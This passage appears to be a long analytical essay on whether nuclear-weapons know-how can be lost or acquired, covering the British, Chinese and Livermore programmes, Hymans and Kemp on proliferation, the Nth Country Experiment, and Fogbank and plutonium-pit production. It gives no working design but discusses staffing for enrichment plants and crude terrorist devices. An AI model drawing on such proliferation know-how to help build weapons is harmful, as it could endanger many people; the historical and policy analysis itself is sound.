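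The veterans could list the bomb's components clearly and explain how it worked, but their practical knowledge had large gaps. The twenty of them had been spread across many parts of a laboratory of three thousand people, but some of its work had involved none of them. They knew some useful tricks for handling plutonium, for example, but little about its metallurgy, and none of them knew how to make a container that could safely hold the molten metal. This fits Benjamin Sims's point that knowledge of nuclear weapons is spread over many specialties.

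The project outgrew its plans, as Los Alamos had. In November 1944 officials had imagined a postwar research establishment of fewer than 400 people, covering both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons alone. Staff repeated experiments whose numerical results were already in American files. Making the parts also proved harder than describing them, even in fields where staff had felt confident. No method of casting kept the explosive charges exactly to shape, and firing trials did not show that the flaws were small enough to tolerate until the summer of 1952, a few months before the test.

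MacKenzie stresses that the British bomb was not, in the end, a copy of the Nagasaki bomb. The Americans had assembled that bomb on the ground. The British thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon, so they wanted to finish assembling theirs in flight, but then worried that this might accidentally start a chain reaction. In September 1950 the project's leader, William Penney, reluctantly changed the design of the bomb's centre. The team changed it again in 1951, to a version more sensitive to imperfect implosion.

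This is weaker evidence than it first appears. The British departed from the American design because they had a different safety standard, and there is no sign that they tried to reproduce its core and failed. The episode does show that a borrowed design is no longer proven once its new owners change it. They then need people who can judge whether the changed version will work. A government that rearmed decades from now could easily face the same problem, because its aircraft, suppliers and safety rules would probably differ from those its old warheads were built for.

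The design was also less difficult than the five years suggest, because Britain had fewer resources for producing fissile material than the Americans had, and other parts of the British government were reluctant to release skilled staff. Even so, the team had to rush in the last year and solved serious problems with the design, assembly and electrical system only just in time. If the plutonium had arrived much earlier, the bomb would probably not have been ready.

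### France and China: no design to copy

Historians know less about the French programme. Several French scientists had worked on producing fissile material during the Manhattan Project, but none had worked on weapons. Many people in postwar France believed that only a superpower could afford a bomb, until the British test of 1952 suggested otherwise. The government set up two weapons research centres in 1955, one for nuclear materials and one for explosives. By 1957 the project employed more than 750 people, not counting those producing plutonium, and this number tripled within two years. The project's main task was to solve practical engineering problems.

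In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a prototype bomb but did not deliver it. It did supply a research reactor, design data for a uranium plant and training for thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers. Its weapons designers gave away very little, and the Chinese remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When Moscow withdrew its experts in 1960, the two designers among them left behind some shredded papers on implosion, which the Chinese were able to read and found useful.

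China's programme eventually involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants who learned to prospect for uranium. It took about nine years, and its designers struggled with explosives and metal castings much as their predecessors had. China was also very poor and suffered a famine during those years. It is hard to say how much missing skill, poverty and Mao's politics each contributed to the delay.

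### Pakistan and Livermore

US officials have said that China later gave Pakistan a detailed bomb design, reportedly for a missile warhead that China had tested in 1966. Pakistan still took several years to master implosion. One official remarked that having a recipe does not mean the first cake will come out right. Dennis cites press reports that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, and he judges that the gift did little to speed Pakistan up. If both reports are accurate, Pakistan is an unusually good example of the importance of tacit knowledge, because it was slow even with a tested design and some of the material. But the evidence is weak because it comes from leaks and news stories about a secret programme.

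Livermore is a similar case and is much better documented. When the laboratory opened in September 1952, its staff could read Los Alamos's written work and draw on the American stock of fissile material. Edward Teller was one of the few people there who had worked on nuclear weapons before. Most of the initial group came from Berkeley, and about twenty were physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. Poor relations with Los Alamos made face-to-face help difficult.

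Livermore's first two tests, in March and April 1953, both fizzled. The first explosion was so weak that the tower holding the bomb stayed up. A hydrogen bomb test in 1954 gave less than a tenth of the expected yield, and the laboratory had no successful test until March 1955.

Livermore had its first success two and a half years after opening, with no wait for fissile material. This is probably the closest this history comes to measuring how long a new group takes to learn design. The measurement is imperfect because Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos, and its first two bombs used an unusual core material in the hope of making weapons smaller. A group that had stuck to the proven design might have succeeded at its first attempt. Livermore's failures show that reading a rival's files did not give its designers good judgement about a new design, not that they were unable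 to copy an old one.

### What counts against the thesis

The strongest evidence against the tacit knowledge argument is that first tests abroad nearly always worked. MacKenzie concedes that when he and Spinardi wrote, every overseas programme known to have tested a bomb seemed to have succeeded the first time, though India's ran into a serious problem before its 1974 test. If the craft were as hard to learn as the American designers suggested, some of these newcomers should have failed.

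These programmes may have succeeded partly because fissile material was so expensive that governments had every reason to spend years on rehearsals with explosives and dummy cores before risking any. The teams would then have acquired the skill slowly, through practice, before their first success. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens another part of the argument from tacit knowledge. The American designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their judgement came from nuclear tests. The Soviet, British, French and Chinese teams had never conducted a nuclear test when they built their first bombs, so other kinds of practice must be enough for a basic weapon.

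North Korea is the exception. Its first test, in 2006, essentially fizzled, though the country had plutonium and American intelligence agencies had believed since the 1990s that it had one or two weapons. Sixty years after Hiroshima, a programme could still fail at the supposedly easy step of building a working weapon, but we cannot tell from one failure whether the cause was missing skill, haste or bad management.

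Fissile material is the most serious complication. Apart from Livermore, nearly every programme had to produce its own while designing its bomb, so nobody can say how long the design would have taken with the material already available. Production could require far more people than design. In the wartime American effort, some 45,000 people worked on building the Hanford reactors at the peak, fifteen times the final technical staff of Los Alamos. A project can take five years because producing the plutonium takes that long, with the designers pacing their work to match. Governments also had different budgets and degrees of urgency.

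Hydrogen bombs spread more easily than the tacit knowledge thesis might suggest. The Soviet Union, Britain and China all moved from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had, and only France took longer. MacKenzie infers that tacit knowledge matters less for the second step, and his interviewees did seem more confident that explicit knowledge was adequate for the fusion stage. But the later countries may also have been faster because the Americans had lost time to doubts about whether a hydrogen bomb was possible, which no one after them had, or because they had just built a fission bomb and so had a practised team in place. If practised teams are what matters, a quick second step is to be expected and does not count against tacit knowledge.

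### Hymans: slower programmes and worse management

Later nuclear weapons programmes have taken longer and succeeded less often than earlier ones, even though physics, computers and published designs have all improved since 1945. If only explicit knowledge mattered, the later programmes should have been quicker. In his 2012 book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans counted 17 states that had launched a dedicated nuclear weapons project. The seven that started before 1970 all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded, taking about 17 years on average.

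The second average depends heavily on one case, North Korea. Hymans dates its project from 1980 and its first minimally successful test to 2009, a span of 29 years. The other two successes average about eleven years. One of them was South Africa, which chose a simple design and which Hymans calls truly efficient.

The success rates depend on which states count as having tried. Hymans leaves out those he classes as merely exploring the option, including Nazi Germany, Sweden and Switzerland. He moves Yugoslavia from exploring the bomb to pursuing it because President Tito directly ordered a project in 1974, although nothing came of it. Counting the early half-hearted efforts as failures would make the decline smaller. Hymans calls his data "hardly unimpeachable", but says that other researchers' lists show the same trends. The success rate fell from seven out of seven to three out of ten, and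 a decline would probably remain even if many cases were reclassified.

Hymans finds several obvious explanations for the slowdown insufficient. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s, some twenty years after the slowdown began. Poverty does not explain it, since China succeeded during a famine while Iraq and Libya spent oil money for decades and failed. Half-hearted leadership does not always cause delay. France went from a decision in December 1954 to a test in February 1960, although several prime ministers in between tried to ignore the decision. Inexperience does not explain the slowdown either, as most of the later states had run a research reactor for years before they began their weapons programmes.

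Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, explains the later programmes' results by how they were managed. He argues that a nuclear project needs large numbers of educated people to cooperate, think creatively and take care over details, and that they do this when their superiors respect their professional independence. Many of the later projects belonged to rulers who relied on threats and bribes, and their scientists hid problems, blamed one another and chased impossible deadlines. Following the historian David Holloway, Hymans argues that even Stalin's bomb project fits this explanation, because its physicists kept a surprising amount of autonomy. China's programme, he says, went well when the Communist Party could keep Mao away from it.

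Libya is one of his best cases. It bought everything on offer from A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad, but a US government report found that Libya could not assemble the items and make them work. After Libya gave up its project in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

This explanation also has a problem, because management is hard to measure. An analyst who already knows that a project failed can usually find a bullying minister in its history, and Hymans has to explain why Stalin's and Mao's projects were better run than one might expect. According to a Carnegie Endowment review (2013), he illustrates the argument with four historical case studies. One is Argentina, which by his own account never had a nuclear weapons project.

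Still, Hymans seems right that a state can have the documents and the machines and make no progress. His account overlaps with the tacit knowledge thesis, since frightened people are unlikely to experiment patiently or share what they learn. But the two accounts differ about a disarmed state that decides to rearm. MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect it to struggle because its old designers had died, while Hymans would expect that a state with capable institutions could train new people and do fairly well, as Britain and France did.

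### Kemp: what a small team can learn by itself

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, reaches a much more worrying conclusion about fissile material in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He argues that nearly every state could build a basic 1960s gas centrifuge, a spinning machine that separates the fissile form of uranium from the rest, without foreign help or materials that export controls can stop. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret studies by the American and British governments. Milan, in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could staff a plant able to supply one bomb a year.

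Kemp's claim directly challenges the idea that a shortage of skilled people will keep nuclear weapons scarce. Los Alamos and Arzamas-16 both needed many times the staff originally planned. If Kemp is right, the stage that once took the most people now needs fewer than the 70 Khariton first asked for.

Other evidence suggests that outside help has mattered more than this implies. Albright (2001), in *Preventing Illegal Exports*, found that few states seeking nuclear weapons had managed alone. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, trace the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea, so these programmes at least did not start from scratch. In one of the early American studies, a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission judged that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small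 centrifuge plant. But the contractor thought such a country would need help from a more experienced one to do it quickly, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*.

In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) found that successful programmes almost never recruited foreigners for important work. Instead, they sent their own scientists abroad to train, often in the name of civilian nuclear energy, and then brought them home. Recruiting foreigners is risky because a government without experts cannot easily tell a real one from a fraud. Argentina's president, Juan Perón, put an Austrian physicist named Ronald Richter in charge of his nuclear programme, and in 1951 Perón announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion, which was false. A country that trains its own people abroad may look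 self-reliant in the records, even though its engineers picked up a good deal of unwritten skill in foreign laboratories.

Carrigan illustrates the value of such skill with Iran, whose centrifuges kept destroying themselves for no reason its engineers could see. They eventually discovered that technicians were assembling the machines with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that were enough to throw a rotor off balance. An experienced colleague could have warned them, but they found the cause without one, though they lost some machines and probably weeks of work. The example therefore supports Kemp about as much as it supports the sociologists.

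Kemp and Hymans disagree most about how common the necessary ability is. Kemp thinks that a small team almost anywhere could acquire it, and concludes that controls on technology are no longer enough, so governments should work on why states want the bomb. Hymans thinks that many states cannot organise such a team, however simple the machine. He notes that Iran worked for 25 years before it began to accumulate uranium enriched to 20 percent, well short of weapons grade. Kemp studies what the technology demands, and his twenty countries include many that never tried to build a bomb, while Hymans studies how governments that wanted one actually performed. A government that bullies its engineers can therefore fail even when a few dozen competent ones would be enough to build the machine.

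Neither of them thinks a new programme needs a veteran of an old one. This is a difficulty for MacKenzie and Spinardi's thesis about what happens when the veterans die, but a limited one, because Kemp's study is about enriching uranium, and a state with enriched uranium still has to design and build the weapon. If centrifuges have made the material much quicker to obtain, the design could become a larger part of the remaining delay. How large depends on how long a competent team without any veterans would need for the design alone. No national programme has shown this, because nearly all of them were making their material while they designed the weapon.

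## What could be designed from published physics alone

In an experiment from May 1964 to April 1967, the Livermore laboratory had a few young physicists design a nuclear weapon from published sources. They did not have to wait for plutonium or build anything, so their progress gives some idea of how long a competent team without experienced weapon designers needs for the design alone.

The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment. American analysts had wondered which country would be the fourth to get nuclear weapons. After France tested a bomb in 1960, they began to worry about an unspecified "Nth" country, according to the National Security Archive (2025), an American research institute that gets government records declassified. The experiment was meant to test whether a few well-trained people could design a "credible" nuclear explosive with modest effort and no access to secrets.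 The yield had to be "militarily significant", and the only definition given was that a small number of the weapons should make a real difference to a small nation's foreign relations.

### The physicists and their rules

David Dobson and David Pipkorn began work half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden, an Army officer, joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. All three had received doctorates in physics in 1964, on subjects far from weapons, such as the behaviour of liquid helium. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) includes their recollections of what they had known beforehand. Dobson had a rough idea of the gun and implosion methods, while Selden could not remember having heard of implosion. At his job interview, Selden had brought up all the nuclear physics he knew, and he found it strange that the interviewer didn't mind how little it was.

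They could use any unclassified source they found. But American law treats most information about nuclear weapons design as secret, whoever produces it, so their own notes were classified and they had to work inside the laboratory's fence. The committee overseeing the experiment communicated with them only in writing, since even a raised eyebrow might give them a hint. The physicists also listed possible leaks. Dobson once walked away from a colleague who had started to talk about hydrogen bombs, and none of them asked about an odd paperweight in an office across the hall. Government reviewers have blacked out parts of this list, so outsiders cannot judge how much such hints might have helped.

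The declassified rules allowed the physicists to ask for experimental results as well as calculations. They had to state in writing exactly what they wanted to know. Laboratory staff then worked out an answer using only information and techniques from the open literature. The chronology lists "hypothetical" tests of an explosive component in late 1965 and of the whole bomb in April 1967. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, compared the committee to the New Englander who agrees that a road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the traveller is heading the wrong way.

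This arrangement made the task much easier in one respect. The Soviet and British teams had spent years casting explosives, building instruments and repeating failed trials, whereas the Livermore physicists could write a memo and get an answer from a weapons laboratory's senior staff. Those staff used open techniques, but they knew from experience how to get a reliable result, and a real Nth country would have had to train its own staff to do the same.

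In other respects the rules made the work harder. Dobson and Selden thought finding the right questions was a major part of the problem, and the committee did not help them with that. Early on, Dobson and Selden put off some requests because they did not want to look foolish. James Frank, the veteran Livermore designer who coordinated the correspondence, thought they also lacked the vital experience of defending their work before a larger group of talented colleagues, which is how Livermore normally trained its designers.

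### How long the design took

Early in the experiment, the physicists chose to design a plutonium implosion bomb. They said they could have finished a uranium gun much sooner, but implosion seemed to have more potential and was a more challenging and appealing problem. F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design, commented that a real Nth country's government might care more about quick results than about an appealing problem.

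By December 1965 the team had a complete first design. They expected the final one to take another month or two of calculations, but it took most of 1966. "It was incredible how we kept underestimating the time," Selden told audiences later. If they had known how long it would take, they would have submitted something close to the earlier design. The calculations had unexpectedly brought them to what they called "a completely new level of understanding".

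The project took about three person-years, and the team spent almost half of that writing reports. A national programme could assign far more people, although a larger team would not necessarily learn faster.

The three physicists' 1966 account suggests that they acquired judgement by working through the problem, as the first designers at Los Alamos had done. The experiment seems to count against the tacit knowledge thesis, since nobody taught them how to design a bomb, but it does not show that a basic design needs no judgement. It suggests that able people can acquire enough judgement by themselves in a few years, which matters more for a state that has lost its old designers.

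How able the physicists had to be is less clear, because the experiment did not test what an average team could do. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not. Livermore selected its staff strictly and its postdoctoral researchers even more strictly, and he put these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. A large industrial country could easily find such people, but a small country with few physicists might struggle.

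### Whether the design would have worked

The Department of Energy has blacked out most of what an outsider would need to judge the result, including the technical details and the list of publications the team had read. The two statements in which Frank summarised the experiment's conclusions are also missing.

The surviving fragments of Eby and Germain's critique cast doubt on the design. Livermore's calculations, made with computer codes that the three physicists could not use, disagreed with two of the physicists' numbers. Eby and Germain also wrote that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted". In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Wellerstein (2012) found no evidence in such fragments that the design was a success, though he thought it might not have been a failure either. His hunch was that it would have yielded a few kilotons at most.

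Documents the National Security Archive published in 2025 make it more likely that the experiment succeeded. A 1967 State Department announcement described the result as "a workable nuclear weapons design". In the 1969 report, Frank told audiences that the experiment's success was unclassified, although almost all further detail was secret. The committee had given the physicists a small party in April 1967, with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club".

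Decades later, Dobson told journalists that he and Selden had learned the result only after their final briefing at Livermore, when Frank told them that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. This does not quite fit the 1969 report, in which the laboratory gave them the results of the hypothetical test in April 1967. Perhaps they received only some of the results then, or perhaps Dobson misremembered. "The same order of magnitude" is compatible with a yield well below Hiroshima's.

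The design would therefore probably have produced a substantial nuclear explosion, though perhaps not with the yield its designers predicted. The critics' doubts about the yield are consistent with this, because a bomb can fall short of its predicted yield and still be militarily significant. However, the laboratory judged the design by calculation, and nobody outside the government can check those calculations.

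### What the rules left out

The physicists did not have to produce plutonium, and under their rules they assumed they could make any material into any shape. Dobson and colleagues explain that the laboratory excluded engineering and fabrication to concentrate on design. But these tasks had given the British veterans of Los Alamos a lot of trouble.

A design on paper leaves out the production of plutonium, which would be the main expense for an Nth country, according to an appendix to the 1967 report. The appendix estimates that the plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, in 1960s prices, and would need several hundred staff. The estimate assumes that the plants work as planned.

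Popular accounts often overlook these limits. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a nuclear weapon. The three were not students, and one of the world's leading weapons laboratories answered their technical questions.

Frank told audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would consider the transfer of understanding much harder and at least as important. He said this knowing how the experiment had turned out, so he evidently did not think the three newcomers' success on paper had refuted it.

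### How much was already public

The physicists could learn a great deal from libraries because the US government had begun publishing information about the bomb almost as soon as it used it. It released the Smyth Report, an official history by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Smyth later recalled that President Truman made the final decision to publish it. Smyth wanted scientists to help other citizens make informed decisions about the new weapons.

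Five of the thirteen chapters in Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report) deal with producing plutonium or separating uranium, and one covers work on the bomb itself. The report does not mention implosion. A 2021 review in *Inference* of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy argues that Smyth mainly revealed how hard it was to produce the materials. A reader in 1945 could therefore learn a good deal about which industries to build but much less about how to design the weapon.

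Other publications filled some of the gaps. In 1960 three American scientists explained the basic concepts of bomb design in a report on the Nth country problem for the National Planning Association. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden considered its explanation equivalent to their own understanding in the early months of the experiment. They also found a large literature on explosives, shock waves and reactors, some of it published under Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme to spread civilian nuclear technology.

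Amateurs could use the same material. In the mid-1970s John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, became well known for designing a bomb from public sources. Some have described student designs as roughly feasible, but Inference reports that Hans Bethe, the wartime head of theoretical physics at Los Alamos, dismissed Phillips's work as worthless when he saw it. Wellerstein objects that these designers had no good reason to be confident that their bombs would work. Student designs are therefore good evidence that the general ideas were in circulation, but not that students could build a bomb.

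Details of the hydrogen bomb took longer to become public. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a radical American magazine, planned to publish Howard Morland's conjectures about how the bomb worked. The Department of Energy sued to stop the article and eventually failed. The case drew attention to Morland's conjectures and in effect confirmed some of them. It also made collecting such information a civil liberties cause. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a detailed 1956 weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, which had declassified it by mistake.

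This information did not necessarily make a hydrogen bomb easy to design. In 1966 the Livermore physicists believed their fission bomb was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it. They admitted that more study might change their minds, since they had been in much the same position with fission bombs at the start.

### The dispute over crude weapons

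The Livermore team was designing a weapon for a government, but Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, worried about terrorists, who would settle for much less. In *Nuclear Theft* (1974), written with Mason Willrich, he argued that even an explosion of less than a kiloton could be enough for them if they set it off in the right place.

The Nth Country Experiment does little to settle whether Taylor was right, because its team chose a harder design and aimed for a larger yield. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), Selden thought that a terrorist group could succeed if it was technically very capable and well resourced. In 2006 the arms control specialists Peter Zimmerman and Jeffrey Lewis estimated that a simple bomb would cost about $5.4 million. The political scientist John Mueller responded to such fears by noting that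 al-Qaeda had reportedly set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, most of it for chemical weapons. That suggests the group was not trying very hard, but it doesn't suggest that a determined group would fail.

Taylor's later, more cautious analysis emphasizes practical experience and is close to Wellerstein's position. Wellerstein doubts that three new physics PhDs had enough of the necessary skills between them, but thinks more experienced physicists who knew some engineering and chemistry might have done better. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much practical experience a group would need and how easily it could recruit people who had it. Recruitment is a much smaller obstacle for states, which can draw on their civilian industries.

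### Knowledge that cannot be lost

Some knowledge of the bomb requires neither skill nor detailed records. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) recounts General Groves's 1945 testimony that the big secret was "that the thing went off". Groves, who ran the wartime project, thought this told the world's scientists more than anything else could. Even if a disarmed world lost every designer and drawing, people would still know that nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities.

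They would also know which methods had worked. The Soviet Union used the Smyth Report to avoid some of the Manhattan Project's parallel efforts, which included more than one way of separating uranium. The Livermore team's imaginary country would pay for only one material, and the physicists could accept that limit because they knew either uranium or plutonium could work.

The Livermore physicists also rejected a plutonium gun early on, based on what was known by the 1960s. Los Alamos had worked on one for more than a year before giving it up.

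This knowledge does not always make a programme faster. The Americans had enough money to pursue several methods at once, so knowing which to drop would have saved them mainly money and staff. That may be partly why no later programme was quicker than the first. A poorer country gains more, because it might have to try the methods one at a time, and each wrong choice could delay it by years.

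## What American plants forgot and relearned

The United States has also had to copy its own earlier work. Around the end of the Cold War, its weapons factories stopped making several materials and parts, and years later the government needed some of them again. The effort to resume making one of them, a material called Fogbank, has become the usual example of forgotten nuclear knowledge.

### Fogbank

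Fogbank is the codename of a classified material in some American hydrogen bombs, including the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s. In the early 1990s the government decided to end production, and Y-12 later dismantled its Fogbank facilities, except for a pilot plant that could make small test quantities.

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that runs the American weapons complex, began a programme to make the W76 last another 20 to 30 years, which required new Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later investigated what went wrong. According to its report *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), NNSA had kept few records of how Fogbank was made, and almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left.

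The agency recognised from the start that this was one of the programme's biggest risks. It planned to open a new Fogbank facility early enough to leave two years for relearning the process. In the meantime, staff would practise in the pilot plant and the laboratories would consider a substitute that was easier to make. None of this went as planned. Work in the pilot plant stopped in 2003 because the agency moved the money to other warheads, and resumed in 2004. The agency dropped the substitute early on, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In its report on lessons from refurbishing another warhead, the W87, the agency warns that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often a wrong assumption.

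The new facility was supposed to open in March 2005 but opened about a year late. Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility for 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. The agency and the contractor also disagreed about which safety rules applied. The agency chose stricter ones late in the project, so the contractor had to add protection against earthquakes and bad weather. The manager of the W76 programme could not settle the disagreement because he had no authority over the construction.

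In March 2007 staff found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. That month the agency's head, Thomas D'Agostino, told a House subcommittee that "we are not out of the woods yet" (testimony reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *FOGBANK*, 2008). The agency launched an emergency effort, Code Blue, but did not solve the problem in time. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was finished in September 2008.

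GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, or about 2 percent of the agency's latest estimate for the whole W76 programme. Only $22 million went on solving the production problems. Another $23 million paid for a new attempt at a substitute, and $24 million kept the assembly plant in Texas on standby, partly so that its technicians would not lose their skills.

### The impurity

Los Alamos explained the cause in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. As The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts, staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and the new Fogbank came out purer than the old. But the old material had contained an impurity that it needed to work properly in the warhead, and modern cleaning removed that impurity from the new material. The original makers had never known it was needed. The agency revised the process to restore the impurity,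 and recertified it in 2008.

When Y-12 first made Fogbank, nobody there knew that an impurity in the material mattered. The impurity ended up in the product because of the way the plant happened to work, and since the product performed well, nobody had reason to ask why. The first makers therefore could not have written this step down. People often cite Fogbank as a case of lost tacit knowledge, but it differs from a skill like cycling, where the rider at least knows how to balance.

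Better record-keeping in the 1980s would therefore have helped only if someone had noted details that seemed irrelevant at the time. Keeping the old staff might not have prevented the mistake either. They might have noticed sooner that the new batches were wrong, but they could easily have approved of a cleaner process beforehand.

A plant that keeps running in the same way can make a good product without anyone fully understanding how. A restart changes the building, the suppliers, the equipment and the safety rules all at once, and any of those changes might affect the product. The British had the same difficulty when they altered the American bomb design, and a state that rearmed after several decades would have it too.

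It is less clear how much of the delay the lost knowledge caused. GAO notes that the one-year delay in opening the facility almost exactly matches the one-year delay in the whole programme. NNSA later said that it had been producing Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008, about two years after the facility opened, which is as long as it had originally allowed for relearning the process. The programme might therefore have stayed on schedule if the facility had opened on time, even with the impurity still to be discovered. But the facility opened late partly because Y-12 was out of practice at opening factories, which is also a kind of lost skill.

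### Whether the agency had forgotten

In an August 2009 FAQ, reproduced in full in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA wrote that it "did not lose the recipe for Fogbank or forget how to produce it". The agency described the trouble as normal for any new production line for a complex material, but conceded that the departure of experienced staff had made things harder. Los Alamos, however, titled its article that year "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", which Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* cites.

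The denial is narrowly true, because the agency still had enough documents to reconstruct a process. But when its staff followed that process, they did not get usable Fogbank, and most people would say this meant they did not know how to make it.

Everyone involved except GAO, which had no obvious stake in the debate over new warheads, had some reason to shade the story. In 2007 D'Agostino was asking Congress to support a new warhead that would not need Fogbank, so he had reason to emphasise how difficult and expensive the material was. Congress refused to fund that warhead in 2008, and by summer 2009 the agency wanted to assure people that the refurbished W76 was sound. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which favours disarmament, concludes that the agency only had to give Fogbank some priority to get it back, and that existing programmes can therefore maintain the arsenal without new warheads.

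The people who make Fogbank now seem to understand it better than the original makers did. They know about the impurity and can control it, whereas their predecessors got it by luck. Work in the pilot plant also showed them that certain techniques strongly affect Fogbank's quality. The agency calls the new Fogbank "as good as, if not better than," the original. By 2009 Los Alamos also expected to certify a substitute, although its computer models had not been good enough to support one at the start of the decade.

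That last claim is hard to check. The Navy had preferred Fogbank to a substitute because warheads containing it had worked in nuclear tests. The new Fogbank has never had such a test because the United States stopped testing in 1992, so confidence in it depends on calculations and non-nuclear experiments. The designers' mistake about tritium during the earlier pause in testing is a reason for some caution, though nothing suggests a similar mistake here.

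Problems other than Fogbank also delayed the W76. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work* (2009) describes press reports that, as of June 2009, the Navy had not received a single refurbished warhead, more than a year after successful production began. That August, the NNSA said Fogbank was not delaying deliveries.

### A material that came out of old bombs

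The same GAO audit describes a less famous case, the refurbishment of the B61 bomb. The agency had stopped making one of the materials it needed and assumed it could reuse what was already in the bombs. When tests suggested otherwise, it tried to develop an alternative, overspent by $11 million and could not make the new material meet the requirements.

The agency still finished on time, thanks to three pieces of luck. The military relaxed the requirement, which let the agency use the original material. The agency could recover that material from other B61s it was dismantling. The government also cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds.

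The requirement dated from the 1960s. The agency had been testing the bomb under conditions that the armed forces no longer used, and the military took about four years to tell the agency this and formally change the rule. The people running the programme had inherited a written specification without knowing whether the reason for it still applied.

Both solutions depended on the existing arsenal. A country that had dismantled everything would have no old bombs to take material from and no military command to say which requirements still mattered. The United States will probably have to restart more production. GAO's Allison Bawden told Congress in 2020 that future warheads would need explosives that the nuclear weapons agency had not produced at scale since 1993.

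### Plutonium pits

Pits are a more serious case than Fogbank, because every implosion weapon needs one. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the pits in the present American arsenal. Coggeshall (2020) writes in *Raiders of the Lost Archive* that the plant operated from 1952 until 1989, when it shut down after a raid by the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency. Los Alamos later rebuilt production on a small scale, using plutonium from old weapons.

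The government now wants to make at least 80 pits a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. In January 2023, GAO said this was probably the agency's largest investment ever in weapons production, and found that the agency had neither a comprehensive schedule nor a cost estimate that met GAO's standards.

By law, Los Alamos had to make at least 10 pits for the stockpile in fiscal year 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. It completed its first pit for the new W87-1 warhead in October 2024, according to Defense Daily's *Director Says LANL Exceeds Pit Production Objectives*. Fiscal 2024 ended on 30 September, so the laboratory apparently missed the first target. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether the agency had met its legal requirement, a spokesman declined to answer because the numbers are classified.

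Officials' later statements are hard to reconcile. In January 2026 Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, said the laboratory had exceeded all its objectives for pit production, but he gave no figures. In April the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told a House subcommittee that Los Alamos had "just begun" to produce pits, as Salem reported in *EnergySec* (2026). Wright set a goal of 100 pits during the Trump administration, which ends in January 2029. If the legal minimum stays at 30 a year after 2026, Los Alamos should have made at least 120 by September 2028, so it would be behind that minimum even if it met Wright's goal.

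Savannah River is further from producing anything. In June 2021 the agency estimated that the plant would cost between $6.9 billion and $11.1 billion and be finished between 2032 and 2035, according to WRDW's *Plans OK'd for SRS plutonium facility, expected to cost billions* (2021). By February 2026 the expected cost had passed $22 billion, about twice the top of the original range, and the completion date was September 2035, still just within the original estimate, according to GAO figures in the Arms Control Association's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*. The Energy Department approved full construction of the main processing building on 15 October 2026, as Defense Daily's *DoE Authorizes Full Construction of Savannah River Plutonium Facility* reported.

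### Why pits are taking so long

The auditors mostly blame equipment, buildings and planning. At Los Alamos, the agency delayed installing equipment for making 30 pits a year because it had put its resources into finishing the first W87-1 pit. It also had trouble buying gloveboxes, the sealed steel compartments in which technicians handle plutonium through built-in gloves. GAO had asked in 2020 for a single master schedule covering all the plutonium work, but the agency still did not have one in early 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026). Similar problems extend beyond pits. GAO found that eight of the agency's 12 major projects still at the definition stage were on hold, changing their designs, struggling with them or assessing how such trouble would affect cost and schedule.

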